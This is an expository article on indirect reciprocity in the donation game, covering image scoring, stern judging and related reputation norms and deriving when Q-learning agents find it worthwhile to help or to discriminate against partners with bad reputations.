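# Reinforcement learning agents under indirect reciprocity and image scoring

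## The donation game, public scores and learning agents

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which help comes back from third parties. An agent gives something up to help a stranger, who may never return the favour, but other agents learn of it and become more willing to help the helper later. The biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term, thought that moral systems grew out of arrangements like this one.

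Indirect reciprocity needs a way to spread information about how agents have behaved. Most models use a reputation (or score), a label or number attached to an agent that summarises how observers judged its past actions. Online marketplaces work on a similar principle, using ratings instead of gossip.

For decades researchers studied indirect reciprocity with evolving populations, in which successful behaviour spreads. More recently some have replaced those populations with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, described their study as the first to connect the two literatures. The agents in such experiments are rewarded only for their own payoff. Helping lowers that payoff immediately, and any return comes later and from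 someone else. The experiments test whether the agents learn to help anyway, and under which rules for assigning reputations.

### The donation game

Nearly all of this work uses the donation game, in which a donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The donor cooperates by paying or defects by refusing, and if the donor defects, neither player gains or loses anything.

In *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) set *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, so a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, a net gain of 4 points for the pair. In a single round, though, the donor scores −1 by helping and 0 by refusing, whatever the recipient does, which makes defection the dominant choice.

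Some studies have both players act as donors at the same time, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators then get 4 points each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 5. A player always gets 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 0 instead of 4.

Repeated meetings between the same two players can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who helps now may be helped in return next time. This is called direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. Direct reciprocity requires partners to meet again and recognise each other, which is hard to achieve in a large or anonymous population. Indirect reciprocity requires only that a future partner, possibly a stranger, knows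 the donor's reputation and acts on it.

### Image scoring

Much of the later work descends from the model in Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998) and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998). Every player has an image score that all the others can see. Helping raises the donor's score by one, refusing lowers it by one, and the recipient's score does not change. In the simulations, scores ranged from −5 to +5. Each player's strategy is a single threshold, *k*, and the player helps only if the recipient's score is at least *k*. A player with *k* = −5 helps everybody, and a player with *k* = +6 helps nobody. Since all players start at zero, a player with *k* = 0 helps newcomers but refuses anyone who has refused more often than helped.

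The first simulation had 100 players with random thresholds, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so a player had 2.5 encounters on average and rarely met the same partner twice. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their parent's threshold. By generation 150 almost everyone had *k* = 0, and by generation 166 every other threshold had died out.

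That result is less impressive than it looks, because this version had no mutation, and without mutation the population always ends up uniform. Nowak and Sigmund then gave each offspring a 0.1% chance of drawing a new threshold at random and raised the number of encounters to 300 per generation. The population went through endless cycles. Players who help only recipients with a good enough score displace the defectors. Once everybody is helping, unconditional helpers do just as well as these selective players, because there is nobody left to refuse, and their numbers can increase by chance. Defectors then spread again because many players will help them regardless of their score. In simulations without unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

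In another variant, players looked only at their own score and ignored the recipient's. Cooperation fell below 0.1% of encounters because a good score no longer led other players to treat its holder better.

Cooperation also depended on how much information players had. In further simulations, only about ten onlookers saw each encounter, so players could hold different views of the same individual. Cooperative thresholds, those of zero or less, made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The number of encounters per player was the same in all three, so the decline reflects the smaller share of the group that saw each act.

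To get results they could prove, Nowak and Sigmund also cut the score down to two values. In this version a player is good if it helped on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. A discriminator is a player who cooperates with agents of good reputation and defects against the rest. Suppose that a discriminator knows a given partner's reputation with probability *q*, and gives unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. Cooperation can then be stable only if

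$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, discriminators must know the reputation of more than one partner in five. Players must also interact for more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) rounds per generation on average. That comes to 1.5 rounds if reputations are always known, 2.3 if known half the time, and 9 if known a quarter of the time.

The same equations also imply that, if every reputation is known and a generation lasts ten rounds on average, defectors win whenever discriminators make up less than about 24% of the population. The model does not explain how discriminators would first reach that share, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping that selfish agents will reach it on their own.

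### Norms as tables

Image scoring is a norm, a rule that assigns a donor a new reputation based on an observed action and sometimes its context. It is a first-order norm because it uses only the action. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation.

With two actions and two reputations, a second-order norm is just a table with four entries, each of them good or bad. That allows 16 norms. Four of them get most of the attention, and these are the reputations that a donor receives under each:

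| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under stern judging, helping a good agent or refusing to help a bad one is good, and doing the opposite is bad. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, gave the norm its name after it emerged from their evolutionary simulations. Under simple standing, the only bad act is refusing to help a good agent, while under shunning, the only good act is helping one.

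These four norms all treat donors who meet a good recipient in the same way and differ only over donors who meet a bad one, as *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) sets out. That leaves two entries with two possible values each, so the four norms cover every combination.

Small differences in the table can have large effects after a few encounters. For example, suppose four agents, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dov, all start with a good reputation. The table below shows the donor's new reputation after each encounter.

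| Encounter | Image scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ben refuses Ana | Ben bad | Ben bad | Ben bad | Ben bad |
| 2. Cara refuses Ben | Cara bad | Cara good | Cara good | Cara bad |
| 3. Dov helps Ben | Dov good | Dov bad | Dov good | Dov bad |
| 4. Ana helps Cara | Ana good | Ana good | Ana good | Ana bad |
| 5. Ben helps Ana | Ben good | Ben good | Ben good | Ben bad |

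Under image scoring, only Cara, whose one act was to refuse to help a known defector, ends up with a bad reputation. Penalizing such refusals is the norm's best-known defect. Under stern judging, only Dov, who helped that defector, ends up with a bad reputation. Under simple standing, everyone ends up with a good reputation.

Under shunning, everyone ends up bad, even though three of the five acts were helpful. Ana becomes bad by helping Cara, who had become bad by refusing Ben. When Ben tries to make amends by helping Ana, he stays bad because she is now bad too. Santos and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. In their model, shunning could sustain a population of discriminators, but most of them were labelled bad, so they mostly refused one another.

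The labels "good" and "bad" are arbitrary in these models, because swapping them throughout the norm and the strategies doesn't change the payoffs. Santos and colleagues note that this symmetry reduces the 16 second-order norms to 10 distinct ones. To a learning agent, a label is at first only a 0 or a 1, and the agent has to learn from its payoffs which of the two deserves help.

The example assumes that reputations are public, so all agents hold the same opinion of a given agent. If reputations were private, each agent would hold its own opinion. The example also assumes a top-down norm, which the system's designer fixes in advance. Agents can instead learn for themselves how to judge, which makes the norm bottom-up.

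In papers from 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that can sustain cooperation. They paired each of 256 third-order norms with each of 16 strategies that could depend on both players' reputations. *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation* gives the resulting total of 4,096 pairs. Only eight pairs, which became known as the leading eight, kept a high level of cooperation evolutionarily stable. This means that if everyone follows the pair, a rare mutant with a different strategy earns less than the rest.

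Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, sum up what the eight have in common in four principles:

- Good donors help good recipients, and stay good by doing so.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

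These principles determine five of the eight entries in a third-order norm. The other three can each take either value, which gives the leading eight (2 × 2 × 2). Stern judging and simple standing belong to the leading eight when combined with the discriminator strategy. Image scoring and shunning do not, because each violates the third principle. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, report that with public reputations and very rare errors, all eight are stable whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

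### How a learner learns

The simplest learners in this literature use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, one for each combination of a state (what it observes) and an action. Each Q-value estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. If the agent observes only whether the recipient is good or bad, the table has four Q-values. An agent behaves as a discriminator when helping has the higher Q-value for good recipients and refusing has the higher Q-value for bad ones.

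After each step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\Big]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action taken, *r* the reward received and *s′* the next state. The term with "max" is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from *s′*. The bracket measures how far the experience differed from the old estimate, and the learning rate α determines how much of that difference is added to the table entry.

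The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. A reward that arrives ten steps from now is multiplied by γ ten times. A benefit of 5 at that distance is worth about 1.7 now if γ = 0.9, which is more than the cost of helping, but about 0.005 if γ = 0.5.

Suppose that the state includes the agent's own reputation, that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and that all entries in the agent's table start at zero. If the agent helps someone and loses 1 point, the entry for helping falls to −0.1, and refusing, still at 0, now looks better. If the agent had already learned that a good reputation leads to situations worth 2 points, the same act would raise the entry to 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.08, even though the immediate reward is still −1. The agent starts to favour helping only once its table contains an estimate of the value of a good reputation,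 and it can form that estimate only if other agents are rewarding good reputations.

The agent also needs to try actions that currently look bad. It usually does this through ε-greedy exploration, picking an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picking the one with the highest Q-value. Anastassacos and colleagues used ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, with ten agents and 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. At that ε, an agent with two actions takes the one it considers worse about 5% of the time, so some defections and some acts of help in any such experiment are accidental.

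Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, also used tabular Q-learners, but in a version of the game with one donor and one recipient per encounter. Instead of handling delayed rewards through the discount factor, they had each agent credit the benefit of a donation it received to its own most recent action as a donor. This in effect assumes that the most recent action prompted the donation, which is often reasonable when reputations are public but can be wrong.

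A table works well when there are only a few states. It is impractical when the agent observes a screen of pixels or a long history of encounters, because the agent would almost never see exactly the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the observation as input and can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a policy, which is a network that outputs a probability for each action, and also learns to estimate how much reward to expect from each state. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than expected and less probable if it turns out worse. PPO's contribution is to limit how far a single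 update can change these probabilities. The limit is typically set to 0.2. Under that setting, if an agent helped with probability 0.5 and the result was better than expected, raising the probability above 0.6 gains nothing in the training objective until the agent collects new experience.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping (their name for the limit) and −0.39 without any limit. But those tasks involved one robot and no other learners. Smaller steps don't address the difficulty specific to social games, where an agent's partners are also changing their behaviour.

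### Copying others and learning alone

Agents in evolutionary models and reinforcement learners can change their behaviour in very different ways, even when they play the same game under the same norm. In the model of Santos and colleagues, an individual compares its average payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the further ahead the other is. At the selection strength they used, the probability of copying is 27% if the other is 1 point behind, 50% if the two are equal, and 73% if the other is 1 point ahead.

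Imitation in a population and reinforcement learning in a single agent can be mathematically similar. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives a proof that when a very large population imitates its better-off members, it follows the replicator equation, the central equation of evolutionary game theory. In that equation, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) points out that some forms of reinforcement learning do much the same thing inside a single agent, with actions competing in place of strategies.

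Imitation and Q-learning still differ greatly in practice. An imitator needs to see how well others are doing, and it copies a complete strategy at once. A defector who copies a discriminator immediately knows how to treat both good and bad recipients. A Q-learner has to fill in each entry of its table from its own rewards, one encounter at a time, without ever seeing that a neighbour is doing better. Anastassacos and colleagues also stress that evolutionary models start from a ready-made list of strategies, whereas their learners have to build a strategy from single actions.

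*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) follows the common practice of letting reputations settle before anyone reconsiders their strategy, so a strategy is judged by what it earns once everybody's reputation reflects it. Reinforcement learners usually update earlier, while reputations are still changing and much of what their partners do is still noise.

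Whether imitation or reinforcement learning is the more realistic model depends on the agents. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) argues that experiments often contradict the assumption that people simply copy successful neighbours. Reinforcement learning more clearly suits many artificial agents, which train on their own reward and cannot observe anyone else's.

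Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a mechanism that works under reproduction or imitation may not work for individuals who learn from their own experience. A behaviour is stable if no agent gains by leaving it, and learnable if training reaches it from ordinary starting points. The results on the leading eight show that cooperation can be stable. But Smit and Santos note that universal defection is stable too, because in a population where nobody helps, the first agent to help loses payoff and gets nothing back.

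## When a good score is worth its cost to a learner

A selfish learner has a reason to help only if a good score earns it more later than helping costs now. Geng and colleagues calculated when this holds for tabular Q-learners.

In their model, agents meet in random pairs, and each acts as donor and recipient at the same time. The norm is the two-valued version of image scoring. An agent sees its partner's score with probability *q* and otherwise treats the partner as good. It also knows its own score, so there are four possible situations, each with one Q-value for helping and one for refusing.

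### What one helpful act earns

Suppose everybody has a good score and all the other agents are discriminators. An agent meets a partner and considers refusing to help once, then going back to helping.

1. In the current meeting the agent receives *b* whatever it does, because its partner acts at the same time and responds to the score the agent already has. Helping costs *c* and refusing costs nothing.
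2. At the next meeting, an agent that helped has a good score and receives *b* again. An agent that refused has a bad score, and its new partner refuses it if the score is visible. Its expected benefit is therefore lower by *qb*.
3. At that next meeting the agent helps, which makes its score good again. The earlier refusal has no effect after that.

The loss in step 2 comes one meeting later, so discounting multiplies it by γ. The Q-value of helping minus the Q-value of refusing, or the gap for short, is

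$$Q(\text{help}) - Q(\text{refuse}) = \gamma q b - c.$$

Helping is worth its cost if the gap is positive, which means that γ*q* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always helps earns 4 points per meeting, or 40 in total after discounting. If partners see scores half the time, refusing once saves 1 point now but loses 2.25 points in discounted future benefits. The Q-value of refusing is then 38.75, which is 1.25 lower than that of helping. If partners see scores only one time in five, the loss falls to 0.9 points, so refusing is better by 0.1 points.

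The table gives the gap for some other values, still with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1.

| | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| γ = 0.9 | −0.10 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.48 | 3.95 |

A higher γ cannot make up for poor information. In the first column, the gap approaches zero as γ approaches 1 but never becomes positive. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, *q* > *c*/*b*, is the limiting case for an agent that gives the next meeting as much weight as the present one.

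An agent whose own score is bad faces the same gap. It can expect less from its current partner whether it helps or refuses, so this doesn't affect the choice. Exploration reduces the gap slightly, because a partner that acts at random ignores the score. If discriminators explore with probability ε, the gap becomes γ*q*(1 − ε)*b* − *c*. With *q* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 reduces the gap from 1.25 to 1.025.

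In many other models, an agent is either donor or recipient in a given round, so a score lasts until the agent next acts as a donor. Glynatsi and colleagues derived a formula for the long-term benefit of a good reputation in that setting, assuming no discounting and that every reputation is known. In a population of discriminators, this benefit is exactly *b* if the norm ignores the donor's own previous reputation. A good score is therefore worth about one act of help in both settings.

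### The choice that the agents did not have

In this part of Geng and colleagues' work, the agents learned only half of a discriminator's strategy: whether to help partners with good scores. They had to refuse partners with bad scores. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and state the condition γ*q* > *c*/*b* only for that limited set of strategies.

Suppose the agent can also choose whether to help a bad partner. Image scoring ignores who the recipient is, so helping a bad partner earns a good score and refusing one earns a bad score. Helping still costs *c*, and a bad score still reduces the agent's payoff at the next meeting by *qb*. The value of helping a bad partner minus the value of refusing is therefore also γ*qb* − *c*.

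Discriminating is the best strategy only if the gap in value between helping and refusing is positive for good partners and negative for bad ones. Under image scoring, the gap is the same for both, so the agent should help everyone if it is positive, help no one if it is negative, and has no reason to prefer either action if it is zero. No value of γ makes it best both to help good partners and to refuse bad ones. With *q* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a learner gains 1.25 points by helping a known defector instead of refusing.

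This conclusion is deduced from Geng and colleagues' equations. They don't report it, but they do report the equivalent for direct reciprocity. When two learners play tit for tat against each other, the gap in value between cooperating and defecting is the same in all four situations they can face. A learner with a tit-for-tat partner does best to always cooperate if γ > *c*/*b*, and to always defect if γ is lower. Discriminating under image scoring is much like playing tit for tat against a whole population, and it fails in the same way, as one would expect.

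If the gap is positive, learners should start to help bad partners too. But an agent that helps everyone gives nobody a reason to keep a good score. Suppose a share *z* of the population still discriminates and the rest help unconditionally. A good score then matters only if the next partner is a discriminator, and the gap shrinks to γ*qzb* − *c*. With *q* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the gap reaches zero when discriminators make up 44% of the population. Below that share, refusing yields a higher return than helping, whoever the partner is.

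The equations don't determine exactly how Q-learners would behave around that point. If an unconditional helper first stops helping bad partners, it becomes a discriminator, which makes good scores more valuable again. If it first stops helping good partners, good scores become even less valuable. Which change comes first depends partly on how often the agent meets each kind of partner. A population of learners might therefore hover near the threshold for some time before cooperation breaks down.

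### The same problem in evolving populations

Evolutionary theorists found this weakness long before anyone tried image scoring on reinforcement learners. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in 2001 that a selfish donor has a stake in its own score but not in the recipient's. A player who helps only when its own score needs improving should therefore do better than a discriminator, who also gives up payoff to help when its score is already high and damages its score by refusing when it is low.

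This objection applies most clearly when there are many possible scores. On Nowak and Sigmund's scale from −5 to +5, a player with a score of 4 can refuse several times before anyone with a threshold of zero refuses it in return. With only two scores, a player has no such room to refuse. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations showed that players who look only at their own score can't sustain cooperation by themselves. These players can still displace the discriminators who do sustain it.

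Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd raised a second objection, about errors, in *A tale of two defectors* (2003). Without errors, discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same once everybody helps, and a mixture of the two can keep defectors out if it contains enough discriminators. When intended help sometimes fails by accident, a few well-meaning players get bad scores. Discriminators who refuse to help them get bad scores too and then lose help themselves, a loss that unconditional helpers avoid. Panchanathan and Boyd showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity when there are errors, but that indirect reciprocity can be evolutionarily stable if players use standing, which takes account of why a donor refused. Q-learners that explore will inevitably make such errors.

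Even rare errors also do a lot of damage under image scoring. Glynatsi and colleagues give an equation for the long-run share of good players when observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ. For discriminators under image scoring, that share is one half, however small μ is. A discriminator becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing a bad one, so its new score is a copy of the recipient's. Nothing pulls the population back towards good scores, and errors in the two directions balance out at half. Under stern judging, 99% of players are good when 1% of judgements are wrong.

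Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, found a particularly simple way to show that discriminators cannot win. They compared the average payoffs of defectors, discriminators and unconditional helpers in a population with a share *g* of good scores:

$$P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{defect}} = (1 - q + qg)\,\big(P_{\text{help}} - P_{\text{defect}}\big).$$

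The factor 1 − *q* + *qg* is the proportion of partners whom a discriminator tries to help, which is everyone except those it knows to be bad. It is less than 1 whenever some scores are bad and some of those are visible. A discriminator's payoff therefore lies between those of unconditional helpers and defectors. Unconditional helpers do best if helping raises an agent's payoff, and defectors do best if helping lowers it, which is the evolutionary version of the two equal gaps.

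If such a population starts with plenty of discriminators, it loses its defectors and drifts towards a mixture in which discriminators make up a share *c*/(*brq*), where *r* is the probability that an intended act of help succeeds. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.95, that share is 42%. All three strategies earn the same at that point. A small random fall in the number of discriminators then lets defectors spread, and Brandt and Sigmund conclude that defectors always take over eventually.

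### Attempts to rescue image scoring

Several replies defend image scoring by changing an assumption about the game. Fishman found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can repel defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund thought this unrealistic outside the laboratory, where players join at different times, and instead let players learn more about others as they get older. A discriminator saves the cost of helping as soon as it refuses someone, but suffers for the refusal only in the following round. If it recognises more bad partners in each round than in the one before, its savings stay ahead of its losses. A stable mixture without defectors then exists, provided that players are well enough informed on average and usually play more than one round. This helps little where a system publishes everyone's score from the start, because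 *q*, the probability that a player knows another's score, then stays constant.

*Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012) adds a third, neutral score between good and bad. Unlike the two-score version, image scoring can then support stable cooperation for some benefit-to-cost ratios and error rates. A likely reason is that an agent with the best score can refuse one bad partner and still have a score that others accept, so occasional refusals reduce its payoff much less than constant ones. But the recipient's score still has no effect on the donor's new score, so a learner that knows its own score has no reason to treat good and bad partners differently. Leimar and Hammerstein's player, who acts on its own score, remained a threat in this model, and the paper proposes a different way of updating scores that keeps such players out.

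In the most recent reply, *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) call the problem the scoring dilemma and address it by combining direct and indirect reciprocity. Each player belongs to a neighbourhood and plays some of its games with neighbours and the rest with strangers. With a neighbour, it plays a form of tit for tat, copying what it saw in the neighbour's latest local game, even if that game was with somebody else. With a stranger, it is a discriminator and goes by the stranger's public score. Image scoring updates that score after both kinds of game. This combination can resist both unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors if neighbourhoods are small and neither kind of game is too common.

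This solution probably would not work for reinforcement learners. Kawakatsu and colleagues test stability by comparing a mutant's payoff with the payoffs of its neighbours. An unconditional helper gives some of its extra help to those neighbours, which raises the payoffs it has to beat. A Q-learner learns only from its own rewards, so it does not make this comparison. It can also change one part of its behaviour at a time, for example by continuing to play tit for tat with neighbours while helping every stranger. Refusing a bad stranger lowers its score just as much as refusing a good one, so the two gaps towards strangers are equal again.

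Another option is to let donors choose whom to help. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models donors who can give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection when pairs were random, but almost complete cooperation when donors could choose their partners. Partner choice addresses the incentive problem directly because a donor can pass over a defector and still earn a good score by helping someone else.

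There is also some evidence from people. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, noted that the results of two earlier experiments were compatible with discriminators who use image scoring. Brandt and Sigmund add that people in many experiments are willing to punish others at their own expense, which may explain why people refuse to help defectors even when refusing damages their own reputation. This explanation doesn't apply to a learner whose only reward is its payoff in the game, unless the designer adds an intrinsic reward for punishing defectors on top of that payoff.

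### Making it safe to refuse

A more direct solution is to change the norm so that refusing a bad partner does not lead to a bad score. The usual objection is that this requires too much information. Brandt and Sigmund point out that to judge a refusal, observers need to know the recipient's past, the past of the people the recipient dealt with, and so on. This is a serious difficulty for people who rely on gossip, but a smaller one for artificial agents with public scores, because the scoring system only has to look up the recipient's current score when it records an act.

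Under stern judging, with all scores visible (*q* = 1), the calculation for a good partner is the same as before, and the gap is γ*b* − *c*. With a bad partner the effects on the score are reversed. An agent that refuses keeps the cost of helping and also has a good score at the next meeting. An agent that helps pays *c*, becomes bad and loses *b* at the next meeting. The gap is

$$Q(\text{help}) - Q(\text{refuse}) = -c - \gamma b,$$

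which is negative for every value of γ.

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, a good agent among good discriminators gains 5.5 points by refusing a bad partner rather than helping it. If it refuses, it receives 5 points now and 40 from the next meeting onwards, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41. If it helps, it receives 4 points now but starts the next meeting with a bad score and earns only 35 from then on, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 35 = 35.5.

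The same calculation works for the other norms. The gap is always −*c* plus the discounted value of whatever difference helping makes to the agent's score. These are the results when all scores are visible and everyone else is a discriminator:

| Norm | Gap towards a good partner | Gap towards a bad partner | Is discriminating the best strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
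| Stern judging | 3.5 | −5.5 | Yes |
| Simple standing | 3.5 | −1 | Yes |
| Shunning | 3.5 | −1 | Yes |

Under simple standing and shunning, an agent's treatment of a bad partner doesn't affect its score, so only the cost of helping matters. Stern judging gives a learner a much larger incentive to refuse a bad partner, which should make the right action easier to identify when rewards are noisy.

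Shunning passes this test even though it is a poor norm, because the test doesn't measure how much the population helps overall. Santos and colleagues found that discriminators can be stable under shunning and still often refuse to help each other. When observers make errors, the long-run share of good agents falls to one half, as it does under image scoring.

Geng and colleagues extended the analysis to the leading eight, this time letting agents choose freely in all four situations. With all scores visible and very little exploration, each of the eight strategies is stable under its own norm if and only if

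$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, any discount factor above 0.2 is enough, which is a very easy condition to meet. The same condition applies to cooperating with a good partner in the calculation above, because under all the leading eight norms that is the act that lowers the learner's payoff now and raises it later.

Six of the eight strategies are simply the discriminator. The other two differ only in that a bad agent helps a bad partner. Under the norms that go with these two strategies, a bad agent that meets a bad partner becomes good if it helps and stays bad if it refuses. In that situation the norms work like image scoring, so helping is the better choice whenever γ > *c*/*b*. Under the other six norms, either refusing makes the agent good or neither action does, so the agent does better to refuse.

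The condition can hold even when scores are not visible in every meeting. Geng and colleagues also prove that Q-values change continuously as *q* falls below 1, so a strict preference remains if the loss of information is small enough. They don't give a general figure for how small the loss has to be.

### What stability means for a learner

The stability conditions rest on a general theorem about Q-learning, which Geng and colleagues prove. A set of Q-tables, one for each agent, is stable if every Q-value is correct given how all the agents behave and every agent has a single best action in every situation. Stable means that if the tables are disturbed slightly, learning brings them back.

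In the proof, if every Q-value differs from its correct value by less than half the smallest gap, every agent still prefers the same actions. Each agent is therefore learning about partners whose behaviour is fixed, which is the ordinary setting for Q-learning, so the tables move back to their correct values.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so if even one gap has the wrong sign, no equilibrium exists in which all agents strictly prefer the actions in question. This rules out a stable population of discriminators under image scoring when agents can freely choose how to act towards bad partners, because one of the two equal gaps always has the wrong sign.

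Stability in this sense is local. Under simple standing in the example above, the smallest gap is 1, so the proof guarantees a return only if all Q-values are within 0.5 of their correct values, which are around 40. The true margin may be much wider, since errors that affect both actions equally don't change an agent's preference. A high discount factor makes a good score worth having, but it doesn't widen the guaranteed margin. At γ = 0.999 the Q-values are around 4,000 and the smallest gap is still 1, so the agent has to detect a difference that is very small relative to the values themselves.

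The result also depends on how the agents learn. The theorem describes average learning with a small learning rate, and the simple condition γ > *c*/*b* holds when exploration is rare, though the proof shows only that some rate is low enough. Geng and colleagues reach the same condition for actor–critic learning, the family that includes PPO. But their actor–critic agents are tabular too, and the proofs require that an agent can adjust its behavior in each situation separately. In a deep network, an update made after meeting a bad partner can also change how the agent treats good ones.

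Cooperation can also be common when the gap is not positive. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners can cooperate most of the time in a donation game with no scores and no memory of earlier rounds, where defecting is always better. This happens if they start with high enough Q-values and explore at a rate below 1 − √(*c*/*b*), which is 55% for *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Whenever both agents switch to defecting, their estimate for defection quickly falls. Their estimate for cooperation stays high because they rarely try it, so they soon switch back. An experiment on reputation therefore needs a comparison in which agents cannot see scores, since some of the cooperation might have occurred without scores.

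The theorem also applies to universal defection. When nobody helps, the gap is −*c* towards every partner, under every norm and at any discount factor. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that started as defectors learned each of the leading eight strategies, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this because it concerns stability, not learnability.

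## Why learners often defect under a norm that could sustain cooperation

Under stern judging, a selfish agent's best strategy is to discriminate once the other agents do too. Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether tabular Q-learners would learn this strategy by themselves.

Anastassacos and colleagues paired ten agents at random to play a donation game in which both players act at once. After each encounter, a central observer updated both reputations by stern judging, with a 0.1% chance of recording the wrong reputation. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, with a 10% exploration rate throughout. They fixed the cost at 1, varied the benefit, ran each setting with 20 random seeds, and measured cooperation over the second half of training.

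With a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. With a benefit of 5, stern judging did hardly better than a norm that gives everyone a bad reputation whatever they do, and most agents had learned to refuse to help anyone. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation at that benefit for ten individuals who imitate each other (the paper also gives this figure as 75%).

Exploration explains little of this shortfall. Ten discriminators that take the wrong action 5% of the time would have good reputations about 95% of the time and would still help in about 90% of encounters. The incentives were also strong enough. By the formula in the previous section, helping a good partner in such a population is worth about 3.5 points more than refusing. The agents had plenty of time to learn, since each played about 400,000 games.

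### A stag hunt

Anastassacos and colleagues compare the game under stern judging to a stag hunt because universal defection remains an equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the other hunter does the same, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing.

The resemblance is easy to see in a large population where a share *x* of the agents are discriminators and the rest always refuse. Without errors, a discriminator always has a good reputation under stern judging. A defector becomes bad after refusing a good partner, but becomes good after refusing a bad one. If a share *g* of all agents are good, a defector is therefore good a share 1 − *g* of the time. A discriminator receives *xb* per encounter and pays *cg*, while a defector receives *xb*(1 − *g*) and pays nothing. The difference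 is

$$P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{defect}} = g\,(xb - c).$$

Discriminators do better only if they make up more than *c*/*b* of the population. These are the average payoffs per encounter for *b* = 5 and *c* = 1:

| Share of discriminators | Discriminator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10% | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| Almost all | 4.00 | 0.00 |

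The tipping point is 20% here and falls to 10% if the benefit is 10, which fits the higher cooperation that Anastassacos and colleagues found at that benefit. Smit and Santos also found that, when benefits were low, their tabular learners needed some cooperative agents at the start.

A population of ten imitators can cross the tipping point by chance when two or three of them become discriminators at the same time. These discriminators do better than the defectors, so the others copy them. Learners can also drift across the tipping point by chance, but they don't copy the first ones to become discriminators.

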